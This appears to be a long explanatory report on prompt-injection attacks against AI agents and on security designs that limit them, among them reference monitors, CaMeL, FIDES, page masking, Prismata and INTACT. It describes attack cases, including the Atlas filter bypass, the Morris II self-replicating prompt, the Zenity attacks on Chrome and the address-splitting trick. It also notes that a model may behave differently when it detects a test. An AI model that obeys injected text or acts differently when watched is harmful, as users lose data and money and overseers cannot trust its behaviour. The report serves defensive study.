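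Atlas had several filters, which the researchers had to work around. Some judged only the part of the page on screen, and the filter for prompt injection worked poorly in Hebrew. Zenity published no success rate, so the demonstration shows the attack was possible but not how reliable it was. Zenity reported the problem to OpenAI in January. Gulf News reports that OpenAI strengthened Atlas's protections earlier in the year and has extended them to the browsing features in its ChatGPT app. Zenity's post doesn't report any tests of the newer app.

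In a related test, Atlas filled a shopping basket on Amazon and changed the delivery address, but a limit in its code stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. The researchers then got it to ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did. Rufus had no way to tell Atlas from the customer, so the researchers didn't need hidden text to deceive it.

### Prompts that copy themselves

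A computer worm is malware that copies itself from one machine to the next. The Morris worm, which disrupted a large part of the internet in 1988, spread through flaws in ordinary programs. In *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi applied the idea of a worm to language models and called their experiment Morris II.

Their worm was a self-replicating prompt, text that leads a model to reproduce the same text in its output. They tested it on email assistants they had built. Each assistant stored incoming mail and retrieved relevant messages when drafting a reply. If it retrieved the attacker's message, the model copied the hostile text into the reply, along with private information from other messages. The reply then went to somebody else, whose assistant stored it and could spread the text in the same way. In another version, they hid the prompt in an image, and the assistant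 forwarded the message that contained it.

The experiment used Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that can read images. These models are far behind those of 2026, so the success rates no longer matter much. The experiment established that spreading requires an assistant that reads strangers' text and can send text to others, but no flaw in the mail program and no click by the recipient.

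More recent work studies hostile text in systems of several agents, where one agent might read web pages and another fill in forms. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) gave single agents and teams of agents the same tasks, models and tools, and let the attacker control only the content of web pages. One of the paper's attacks first gets the agents to reveal their roles, then gets them to keep handing the task to each other so that it never finishes.

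The attack had no effect on single agents, but against teams it succeeded 80% of the time on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected it in 92% of cases. Adding warnings to the agents' instructions cut the success rate from 100% to 8% for one model but helped the others only a little.

The hostile text stays within one user's system and does not copy itself to anyone else's, so this is not a worm. But it shows that splitting a task among agents can create a weakness that the same model would not have working alone. Malla and Siby suggest two reasons. An agent may trust a message from another agent more than one from a web page, and each agent knows only part of the task, so it may be unable to check whether an address is the one the user asked for.

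### When would a worm keep spreading?

Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent number for a disease R. Suppose an infected agent messages all of its user's 200 contacts. If 5% of them have an agent that reads the message, it reaches ten agents. If the attack succeeds against each with a probability of 10%, then

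R = 200 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 1.

At this threshold, each infected agent produces one new infection on average. If the success rate were 15%, R would be 1.5, and one infected agent would lead to about 58 new infections in the tenth round. At 5%, R would be 0.5, and the whole outbreak would average two infected agents, including the first. Even when R is 1, an agent that reaches ten others has about a 35% chance of infecting none of them, since 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

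The number of contacts is easy to find for any one person, but the other two numbers are unknown. The 5% should include only agents that read incoming messages and can also send messages. The 10% must cover the whole sequence, from the agent obeying the text to the agent sending a working copy.

Published tests give a rough idea of how well better models could limit a worm's spread. In Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. At that rate, R would be 0.02, rising to only 0.4 if every contact had such an agent. At the 3.77% that OpenAI measured for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, R would reach 1 if about 13% of contacts had one. Neither test involved a self-replicating prompt, which may be harder to get right than an attack on a single victim. But the comparison suggests that wider use of agents could make a worm possible even if attacks don't improve.

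The formula leaves out several things. Friends share many contacts, so some messages would go to agents that had already received one, which would slow the spread. Public posts and large group chats could reach far more than 200 people. A company whose model runs many of the infected agents might notice the same text in thousands of accounts and block it, even if the messaging service can't read the messages.

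People can also spread malware without agents. SORVEPOTEL spreads through files sent in WhatsApp messages from victims' accounts, and Trend Micro's telemetry recorded 477 cases, 457 of them in Brazil. Recipients had to open the file themselves. If agents opened such files for them, a similar outbreak could spread faster.

It is unclear whether a worm that spreads from agent to agent has ever appeared outside a test. Morris II was a laboratory experiment, and Zenity demonstrated only the first step of a chain. Zenity's accounts and Unit 42's study of ClawHub mention no such worm in real use, but neither Zenity nor Unit 42 was looking for one. The malicious skills, however, were real attacks and spread through registries that anyone could publish to.

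## Which security models limit what a deceived agent can do?

Long before language models, computer scientists restricted untrusted programs by putting the limits in separate code that those programs could not change. The same approach suits a personal agent because it doesn't depend on the model recognising every deception. The model may follow malicious instructions in an invoice, but separate software controls whether the resulting action goes ahead.

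### A monitor the model cannot bypass

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. Some would write their own programs, and a malicious user could write one that tried to read other people's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do.

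A reference monitor must be tamper-proof, impossible for any program to bypass, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson explained how GCOS III, a commercial operating system, fell short. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of GCOS III ran with that check suspended. GCOS III could not itself serve as the monitor, because it and its supporting software contained 200,000–300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

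A language model makes a poor monitor for similar reasons. Nobody can test how it responds to every possible text, and the text it checks can change its behaviour. The monitor for a personal agent should therefore be ordinary code between the model and the tools. It also needs its own protection, which Muse's Sentinel lacked because it ran on the same virtual machine as the agent.

Anderson also doubted the value of "tiger teams", which test a system by trying to break into it, because a team that finds no flaw hasn't shown that the system is secure. But if a monitor is small, engineers can argue from its code that certain actions are impossible, whatever the model does.

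*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out principles for protecting data on shared computers. One principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. For a personal agent, this means also checking less obvious ways for data to leave, such as a calendar invitation or the address of an image. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that remember the results of earlier checks. An agent that had permission to use the bank last month should not automatically have it today.

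Complete mediation also depends on identifying the source of every request, which is difficult with a personal agent. The harness can detect that the model produced a payment call, but not whether the user's request or a line in the invoice led to it. The agent's login doesn't show this either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorized to take.

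Another of the 1975 principles is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. Booking a train doesn't require access to the mailbox, and paying the plumber requires only access to one attachment and permission to make one payment. A cautious harness would run the three errands separately, with different tools for each, but sorting the inbox would still require access to every message in it.

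Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a simple version of least privilege on AgentDojo. Before the task starts, the defence, Tool Filter, asks the model to discard any tools it won't need. This cut the number of successful prompt injections from 152 to 20. The remaining attacks presumably used tools that the task also needed.

### Rules against dangerous combinations

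Some rules restrict combinations of access that are more dangerous together than apart. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving an agent access to private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally at the same time. He argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out its user's data. He is suspicious of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

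An agent that does all three errands in one session has the full trifecta. It reads the person's mail, some of that mail comes from strangers, and it can send messages and fill in forms. Removing any one part would stop the invoice from leading the agent to send out the bank's messages. It would not always stop a false payment, because an attacker can get money sent to the wrong account without learning any secrets.

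Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers payments. Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in a session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. The table applies each possible restriction to the three errands.

| What the agent goes without | What the person gives up | What an attacker could still do |
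|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The agent ignores mail from strangers, so it can't sort the whole inbox | Send a false invoice from the plumber's hacked account |
| Sensitive systems and private data | The agent can look up trains but can't open the mailbox or use the bank | Mislead the person about trains |
| Changing things and communicating | The agent prepares the payment and the booking, but the person has to submit them | Get the agent to misdescribe a message |

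Meta allows an agent to have all three properties only under supervision, such as human approval or another reliable check. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then disabling outside communication before it opens private data. In the running example, it could read the timetable and then the mail, but it could no longer book the train.

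OpenAI uses a less restrictive approach called source-and-sink analysis. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the agent, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The agent keeps both, but software checks what passes between them. OpenAI's Safe Url system is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. It then either shows the person the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way.

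This kind of check could stop the agent from sending the bank's messages to a stranger, and the person would lose little beyond some time answering questions. But the check has to recognise private information, which a fixed ban on outside communication does not. It also wouldn't protect against a false account number, because the agent would send that number to the person's own bank, as the person asked.

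### Keeping strangers' text away from the planner

These rules treat the model as a single unit, so one hostile message can affect everything it does afterwards. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. He wanted an assistant that could update his to-do list from a colleague's email without obeying a stranger's email that told it to delete everything.

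In his design, a privileged model plans the work and can call tools, but never reads untrusted content. That content goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. Ordinary code stores the quarantined model's output in a named variable and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model can then output a call to send the contents of "summary 1" to a colleague without reading the summary.

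This stops a hostile email from controlling the planner, but it doesn't make the summary safe to send. The variable might contain private information or an address chosen by an attacker. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in work published by Google DeepMind, addresses this by tracking where each value came from. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

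*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how the original works. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools and tags the values that the quarantined model extracts. A policy allows or denies each tool call based on the call, its details and their tags. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. They describe where data came from and where it may go, whereas Hardy's capabilities gave permission to use a file.

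### How the labels combine

Security researchers call this method information-flow control. It labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and the simplest version has two levels of each. When a program combines data, the result is as secret as the most secret piece and only as trusted as the least trusted one.

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also describe a more detailed version. Each value has a list of people who may read it and a list of people who could have written it. When a program combines values x and y, the lists combine as follows:

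readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

writers(x, y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

The operation ∩ gives the people on both lists, and ∪ gives everyone on either. Suppose the person and the bank may read a bank message, and the person and the plumber may read the invoice. Only the person may read a summary of both. The summary's list of writers includes the bank and the plumber, since each could have influenced it.

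The labels become restrictive when a model reads the data. Nobody can be sure which words in the input affected the output, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. Everything a model produces after reading a stranger's email therefore counts as untrusted, including a payment the user asked for.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies that use the labels. The first permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and all its details are trusted. The second permits the agent to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. The second policy alone doesn't stop a prompt injection, but it limits what the attacker can obtain. Together, the policies prevent a hostile email from starting a data transfer and prevent the data from reaching the wrong people.

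FIDES reduces the amount of text hidden from the planner. It hides data in a variable only if reading it would make the planner's input less trustworthy. If the sender and date of an email are trusted, the planner can read them while the body stays hidden. A FIDES policy can also set different requirements for different parts of a tool call. For example, it can require a message's recipient, but not its text, to come from a trusted source.

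### The invoice, step by step

In a design like CaMeL, the planner would see only the request to pay the plumber's invoice and a list of tools. It might write this plan, in which "reader" stands for the quarantined model:

```
message = latest_message(sender=contacts["plumber"])
invoice = open_attachment(message)
total   = reader("sum due", invoice)
account = reader("account number", invoice)
pay(to=account, amount=total)
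```

The interpreter finds the message and opens the attachment. The plumber's address comes from the user's contacts, so it is labeled trusted. The invoice is labeled untrusted because anyone who controls the plumber's mailbox could have written it. The reader extracts the sum and the account number, and both inherit the invoice's label. The interpreter then passes the proposed payment and these labels to the policy.

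If the invoice contains the attacker's paragraph about forwarding the bank's messages, it may completely deceive the reader, but the reader can't search the mailbox or send anything. The paragraph never reaches the planner, and the planner's program has no line for sending mail. The attacker can't add a second payment either. *CaMeLoT* explains that he can only change the value of a variable.

That is enough for him to steal money. He can put his own account number on the invoice, without any hidden instructions, and the reader will extract it correctly. If the policy checks only that the plan came from the user, the agent pays him. If the policy also requires a trusted account number, it stops the payment, but it would also stop payment of the real plumber's invoice, because the label shows only that an outsider could have chosen the number, not whether the number is right.

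A better policy would compare the account number with the payees the person has already approved at the bank. The agent could then pay a plumber the person has paid before, up to a fixed limit. The person would have to decide whether to pay a new plumber, or a previous one who had changed banks. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can request the user's confirmation when an action depends on a sensitive value.

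Hostile text can still affect what the person reads. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. They treat the agent's replies to its user as inconsequential, so their policies don't check them. If the agent filters someone's mail, an empty summary could hide a warning from that person.

The design can limit this damage by giving the reader one message at a time. A hostile email could then affect its own summary, but it couldn't make the agent file the plumber's warning among the newsletters. If the reader received the whole inbox together, one hostile email could affect how the agent handled every message.

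The order of the agent's actions can also reveal information. Suppose a plan tells the agent to pay the invoice if the account has enough money and otherwise ask the plumber for more time. If the agent asks for more time, the plumber learns that the balance is low, even though the agent never sent it to him. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks, because a rule strict enough to do so would block too many ordinary tasks.

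### Security and lost tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared these designs on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks with GPT-4o. They counted successful injections in runs with attacks and completed tasks in separate runs without attacks. The averages below weight the four kinds of task equally.

| Design | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
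| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| All untrusted text hidden, no reader | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% | 46.5% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

The ordinary agent completed 84% of the tasks, and FIDES with policy checks completed 50%, so someone who switched to FIDES would lose about four in ten of the tasks the ordinary agent could complete. The difference was smaller during attacks, when the ordinary agent completed 72% and FIDES again completed about 50%. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but that basic agent was under the same policy checks.

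Without policy checks, FIDES still allowed 21 injections because the planner could choose to reveal hidden text to itself. So the policy checks are necessary even though the two models have separate jobs.

A zero in these results means that no attack broke the policy, but an attack could do harm without breaking it. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with policy checks, which the researchers rejected after examining them. Across all the designs, they excluded attacks that the policy had blocked. They also excluded actions that the policy permitted and attacks that changed only the text of a message, although both could still matter to a user.

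Costa and colleagues used a fixed attack. That would be a serious weakness in a test of a filter, but it matters less here because the policy checks rely on trust labels, which more persuasive text would not change. To get past the checks, an attacker would need to find a wrong label, a gap in the policy or a mistake in the code.

FIDES completes more tasks with better models than GPT-4o, which is old. With policy checks, it completed 68% of travel tasks using OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3% worse than an ordinary agent with o1. Many of GPT-4o's failures came from confusing variables or making unnecessary calls, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. Other failures were intended, because several banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent.

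### When the plan depends on the content

A planner that can't read the mail may not know what to do next. Let T(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the mailbox and other data have the contents d. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible contents:

⋂ T(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d.

Paying an invoice meets this condition because the agent can always follow the same steps: find the invoice, extract the details and pay. "Do whatever the plumber's email asks" doesn't, because the email might ask for a payment, a photograph of the sink or a new appointment. The researchers classify only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 10% of its travel tasks as depending on the data in this way, compared with 44% of banking tasks and 43% of Slack tasks.

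One solution is to give the planner a small, fixed amount of information about the content. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner can query the quarantined model about whether there is a request and restrict the answer to "yes" or "no". If it is "yes", the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without access to its contents.

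A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, which is too little to contain an attacker's instruction. But an attacker can still cause a wrong answer, and sometimes that is enough for the attack to succeed. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, the text of the invoice can influence the answer. The protection also weakens as the planner receives more answers, since 20 of them have more than a million possible combinations. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of the version they tested, so the AgentDojo results don't show how well restricted answers work.

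The planner can also prepare for several possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's separation to agents that operate a screen, and finds that a plan written at the start can work in situations that seem to require constant adjustment. The plan includes checks of what is on the screen and branches for different results. But if the user describes the task vaguely, the number of branches can grow exponentially, which raises the cost and makes success less likely. The paper still identifies dependence on data as the main limit on how much work an agent can do securely.

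Narrow requests also limit what a deceived agent can do. "Pay the plumber's invoice if it is under 200" gives the planner nearly everything it needs. With "Deal with my inbox", most of the decisions depend on what the senders wrote, and no planner can remove that dependence without asking the user what they want.

### Who writes the policies?

Somebody has to decide how much to trust each piece of data, which is harder in a person's mailbox than in a test. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, but the maker of a real agent doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, but a message from the plumber's hacked account would pass that check.

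A correct policy can fail if the data it relies on has the wrong label. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the description of each transaction but treated the amount as trusted. GPT-4o flagged a transaction as suspicious because the amount was high, and changed the password without reading the description, which the policy permitted. In practice, a stranger who sends someone money can choose the amount, so the amount is not fully trustworthy.

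Sensible rules can also block ordinary tasks. If only the sender and recipient of an email may read its contents, the agent can't give the bank the account number from a plumber's emailed invoice. The policy needs an exception for payments, and attackers can try to exploit any exception.

Most people should not have to write these rules. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users make mistakes when they have to translate their idea of protection into a very different language. The agent's maker can supply general rules instead, and Costa and colleagues needed only three generic policies for all the tools in their test. Denying access by default also helps, because users notice when the agent wrongly refuses a task but may never notice when it wrongly allows one.

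Researchers are developing ways to check the rules themselves. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a small formal language for agents with labelled data. In this language, changing an untrusted value cannot affect any value that passes a test for trust. The language can also express the rule that secret messages may go only to recipients on an approved list. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events, so that software can check a plan before running it. Neither method can detect whether the original data was labelled correctly.

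A harness could also use another model to make labels less restrictive, for example by marking an email trusted if a prompt-injection detector finds nothing in it. The agent would complete more tasks, but its security would again depend on a model's judgment about hostile text. Costa and colleagues mention this possibility but warn against diluting the guarantee.

### Is the lost usefulness worth it?

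People use personal agents because they can handle tasks nobody programmed in advance. Secure designs deliberately give up part of that ability. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers whose patterns constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers consider the added security worth the loss.

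CommandSans, a filter that deletes instructions addressed to AI systems, stopped most attacks on AgentDojo without reducing the number of tasks GPT-4o completed. FIDES was more secure but left far more tasks unfinished. However, filters are more vulnerable to attackers who adapt than strict checks like those in FIDES. An agent could combine the two, using a filter when it reads train timetables and reserving strict checks for payments, outgoing mail and password changes.

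This would put most of the inconvenience where a mistake could do serious harm. The agent would also ask for approval less often, which matters because people get tired of answering. Many people would accept an agent that stops before following payment instructions in a stranger's file, so the loss of banking tasks in the AgentDojo results is less discouraging than it looks.

The strict checks also rest on assumptions that earlier attacks have violated. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages, the maker's instructions and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. CometJacking put an attacker's words in place of the user's request, where FIDES would have labelled them trusted. A malicious skill could do the same through its instructions to the agent. Willison adds that such designs help developers but do little for people who combine tools from different sources themselves.

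AgentDojo's agents also have an advantage over an agent in a browser because their tools return data in separate fields, such as the sender, date and body of an email, and the harness can label each one. A web page can mix a bank balance, an advertisement and a stranger's comment without giving the harness any way to identify the source of each.

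## How can those limits be enforced on real web pages and computers?

A browser has more information about a page than it usually passes on to an agent. It builds each page as a tree of elements, such as headings, links and buttons, known as the Document Object Model (DOM). It also keeps track of which site each document came from and what, if anything, each element can do. A link, for example, can open another page.

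Most agents receive the page as a screenshot or as text, which leaves out nearly all of this. An advertisement and the site's own checkout button become, as Iqbal puts it, "both just text". This loss undoes three protections. The same-origin policy no longer separates one party's content from another's. Filters that remove hostile code from comments don't stop prompt injections, which are ordinary prose. Browsers also rely on a person to check the address bar and to click before a site can do certain things, but an agent may click when nobody is looking.

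Web pages also contain material from many parties. Iqbal cites figures that 92% of pages include third parties, and that the median site among the top thousand includes 66 third parties. The browser's records understate their role, because anything a third party's script writes into a page counts as the site's own. Iqbal loaded 1,270 pages in September 2026 and recorded which script created or changed each element. Third parties accounted for 22.7% of a page's elements on average, compared with 10% in the browser's records. The browser missed 90% of the third-party elements that accept typed text.

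Actions on a web page are also harder to check than a mail program's tool calls. A call to send an email includes the recipient and the text. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) points out that on a web page the model outputs something like "click element 101", which could buy a ticket, post a public comment or reset a password. To find out which, a security program has to read the page, which may contain the attacker's text.

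In the running example of the train, the booking page shows the railway's timetable, a hotel advertisement and comments by other passengers. In one comment, an attacker tells AI assistants to change the email address on the traveller's account, which would let the attacker reset the password.

### Data flows that cross the boundaries

The security firm Trail of Bits tested several browsers with agents and published its analysis, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, in January 2026. The analysis describes four ways data moves between places that a browser would normally keep apart.

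| Data flow | What the researchers made an agent do |
|---|---|
| Outside content enters the conversation | Claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| Private data from a signed-in site enters the conversation | Read the user's name from an account page |
| The conversation changes the browser's logins or history | Sign the user in to an account that the attacker controls |
| Data from the conversation leaves in a web request | Put the data into a web address and open it |

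An attacker who combines the first, second and fourth flows can steal data from any site where the user is signed in. In the third, which is less familiar, a person who doesn't notice that they are in someone else's account may type private information into it, and the attacker can read it later.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. Its analysis is good evidence that these paths exist, but it gives no success rates, so it doesn't show how often an attack would work.

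The firm recommends a same-origin policy for agents. The harness would list every site and file the agent has read in a session. While that list was empty, the agent could open any page. After reading one site, it could contact only that site. After reading two, it could contact nobody, because there would be no way to tell which had influenced the model.

The rule is simple enough for ordinary code to enforce, but it would block many errands. An agent that compared fares on two booking sites could not buy a ticket from either. An attachment counts as a separate source, so an agent that had read the plumber's invoice could not then open the bank's website.

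It also wouldn't stop the hostile comment on the booking page, because the comment and the account settings belong to the same site. Trail of Bits demonstrated this kind of theft on Instagram, where a hostile direct message got the agent to collect the names of the user's contacts. If the agent could operate the page, it could send those names out through Instagram's own chat.

### Chrome's layers

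Google's design for Chrome is less strict and uses several partial defences. Parker described it in December 2025 in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a few weeks before Google launched the auto browse feature on 28 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users*, 2026).

The model that plans the agent's actions reads the page. Google trains this planner on known attacks and uses Spotlighting to mark untrusted text, but Parker accepts that the planner remains vulnerable. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, therefore checks each proposed action before Chrome carries it out. The critic sees a description of the action but no raw web content, so the hostile comment can't reach it directly. CaMeL partly inspired this arrangement. If the planner proposes changing an account's email address while booking a train,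 the critic should veto the change. The planner then tries again, and it can hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

The critic's job is easier than the planner's, but its verdict is still a model's judgment. It also can't assess information it isn't given. For example, a payment to the account on a false invoice would appear to the critic to serve the user's stated goal.

The next layer limits which sites a task can involve. Parker describes two lists, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A gating function decides which sites are relevant, without access to untrusted web content. If a frame inside a page comes from a site on neither list, the model never receives its content.

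Google initially built only the second list, which would explain why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Gemini in Chrome reading frames from other sites in early 2026. Even with both lists, the passengers' comments would pass the check. So would text that an advertiser's script writes directly into the page, because, as Iqbal notes, it carries the site's own origin.

A classifier also checks every page for prompt injections while the planner works, and can block actions based on content it flags. Finally, Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, or signs in with Google's password manager. Parker says the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase, a payment or a message, which is a weaker promise because the agent has to recognise that the step is sensitive.

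### How Chrome's design has fared

Google attacks its own agent with automatically generated malicious sites and tracks how often the attacks succeed, but Parker doesn't give the success rates. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes a later test system with thousands of simulated websites. When the agent goes to what looks like YouTube's real address, for example, a program intercepts the request and returns an imitation of the site. Google chose this method because a model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

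The best outside evidence comes from Zenity's demonstrations in August 2026. According to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy*, Chrome did best of the five products attacked. The researchers could not get Gemini to tamper with files on the user's computer, and they got it to open a malicious address only by splitting the address into pieces for Gemini to put together. But they did get it to delete servers the user rented from Amazon. The critic should have vetoed that, and Chrome should have asked the user, so both layers presumably failed.

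Google was the only one of the five makers to patch every flaw that Zenity reported, so a later test might go better. Zenity's tests were demonstrations by experts and don't provide a success rate either.

Google hasn't changed the basic design much since. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) presented the same critic, site limits and confirmations to business customers, without test results. Chrome's browsing history now also marks pages that an agent opened in the background, which helps a person work out afterwards what happened. Employers who pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can apply the same rules to agents and employees to prevent leaks of company data.

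Google has also begun asking websites to help. WebMCP lets a site offer tools directly to an agent, such as a function that searches for trains. In its security advice for WebMCP, covered in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*, Google says that the nature of language models makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself". A site's developers can label a tool's output as untrusted if it includes comments or reviews. They can also mark tools that only read data, so that the agent can skip unnecessary confirmations. But a malicious site can write false labels or put an injection in a tool's description.

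### Hiding untrusted parts of the page

Three research designs from 2026 are meant to restore boundaries within a single page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on the site's owner to label the parts of the page that hold other people's content. Labelling GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit took 15–30 short rules per site.

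Before the agent sees the page, the harness replaces each labelled part with a placeholder. On the booking page, the agent would see a box marked "comment 3" in place of the hostile comment, but it could still use the timetable and buttons to book the train.

When a task requires information from the hidden parts, the agent can ask a quarantined model a question about one placeholder. The model may answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or one of at most ten options. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element, so it can't extract text letter by letter. If a task needs free text, such as a person's name, the user must approve it before the agent sees it.

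Nikolić and colleagues tested this defence with three models on 100 tasks across ten websites they had built. The agents completed about as many tasks as without it. On 41 kinds of GitLab task, the agents failed at some that required free text, but their completion rate recovered fully when a user could approve the text.

The researchers strengthened the attacks from WASP because the original ones no longer worked on recent models. The new attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4, 8% when its instructions included a warning, and never with masking. The last result follows from the design, since the agent can't obey text it never receives. But when the researchers mislabelled one element as trusted, the success rate with masking rose to 6%, which removed most of masking's advantage over a warning.

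That matters because most sites have no labels. The researchers had a model write them, using a copy of the page with all the text removed so that an attacker could not influence the model. Their figures imply that it missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com and about 10% on GitLab. Masking based on these labels is still a useful filter, but it no longer guarantees that every untrusted element is hidden.

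Even correctly labelled answers can be false. Suppose the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are hidden from the agent, so it asks the quarantined model whether each one is "dotfiles" and acts on the first "yes". An attacker who has planted another project in the list, and can deceive the quarantined model, can get the agent to open his project instead. The researchers suggest checking every project and treating two "yes" answers as a sign of tampering.

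### Inferring who wrote what

Prismata uses language models to work out who controls each part of a page, without needing the site's owner to do anything. It limits how much of the page the models see while they do this.

For each button, link and form field, one model decides whether the task requires it. The model receives only the user's request and the chain of elements that leads from the top of the page to that item, so a comment elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision.

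The chain itself may still contain a stranger's text, so another check reads it from the top, one layer at a time, and labels each layer before reading the next. A heading such as "Reviews" usually comes before the reviews, so the check can mark everything below it as user content without reading it. The check never gives anything more trust than the element that contains it. Villa and Tan took this idea from Biba's 1977 model of data integrity.

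Another model, which is given only the request, determines what kinds of content the task needs. For the train request, it should classify comments and advertisements as unnecessary, and the harness then removes them. If the person had asked for the most popular hotel near the station, the reviews would stay, but the agent could not click anything in them. In both cases, the harness would reject a click on the account settings.

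The design depends on untrusted content rarely appearing in the chain without a warning above it. Villa and Tan checked this on 5,664 pages, with two language models doing the labelling. Of 90,408 paths to untrusted content, 1,086 led on to something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those had no earlier warning. The researchers report this as 0.1% of all paths, but it is 8.7% of the 1,086 where a missing warning matters, although most of the 94 cases were ordinary links.

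Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7% across three kinds of hostile pop-up. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it. The agent performed poorly even without Prismata, so the effect on a more capable agent is uncertain. Attacks that adapted to the defence also failed, but the researchers tried them on only 20 tasks.

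Prismata works only on text, so an agent that also looks at screenshots could still read an instruction in an image. It isn't designed to stop attacks that stay within the task, such as fake reviews when the person has asked for the best-reviewed hotel.

### Deciding on one element at a time

Iqbal criticises both designs because one model plans from the whole page, so anything the labels miss can affect every action. His system, INTACT, shows the planning model one element at a time. The model also receives the user's request and a list of the operations chosen so far, without the text of the other elements.

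The hostile comment on the booking page may completely persuade the model. But at that point the model can only choose an action on the comment itself, and the harness applies the web's own rules, under which a paragraph can't be clicked. The model makes a separate decision about the account settings, which the comment can't affect.

INTACT records which script created or changed each element, so it can identify third-party material without a model's judgment. The harness then asks the user before acting on any of it.

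Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and simulated an already deceived agent by telling the planning model to obey injected instructions. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed the attack on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of the attacks got through the planner, and none went further than a request for the user's consent.

Most of those came from one type of attack, in which the attacker adds a text field or button and asks the agent to use it. When one of these was in the page itself, over 40% of the attacks led to a consent request, usually for a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. The model never copied another party's data into the attacker's field, because it hadn't seen the data. The requests would also be fairly rare in normal use. Without attacks, INTACT would have interrupted the user in 112 of the same 1,091 tasks.

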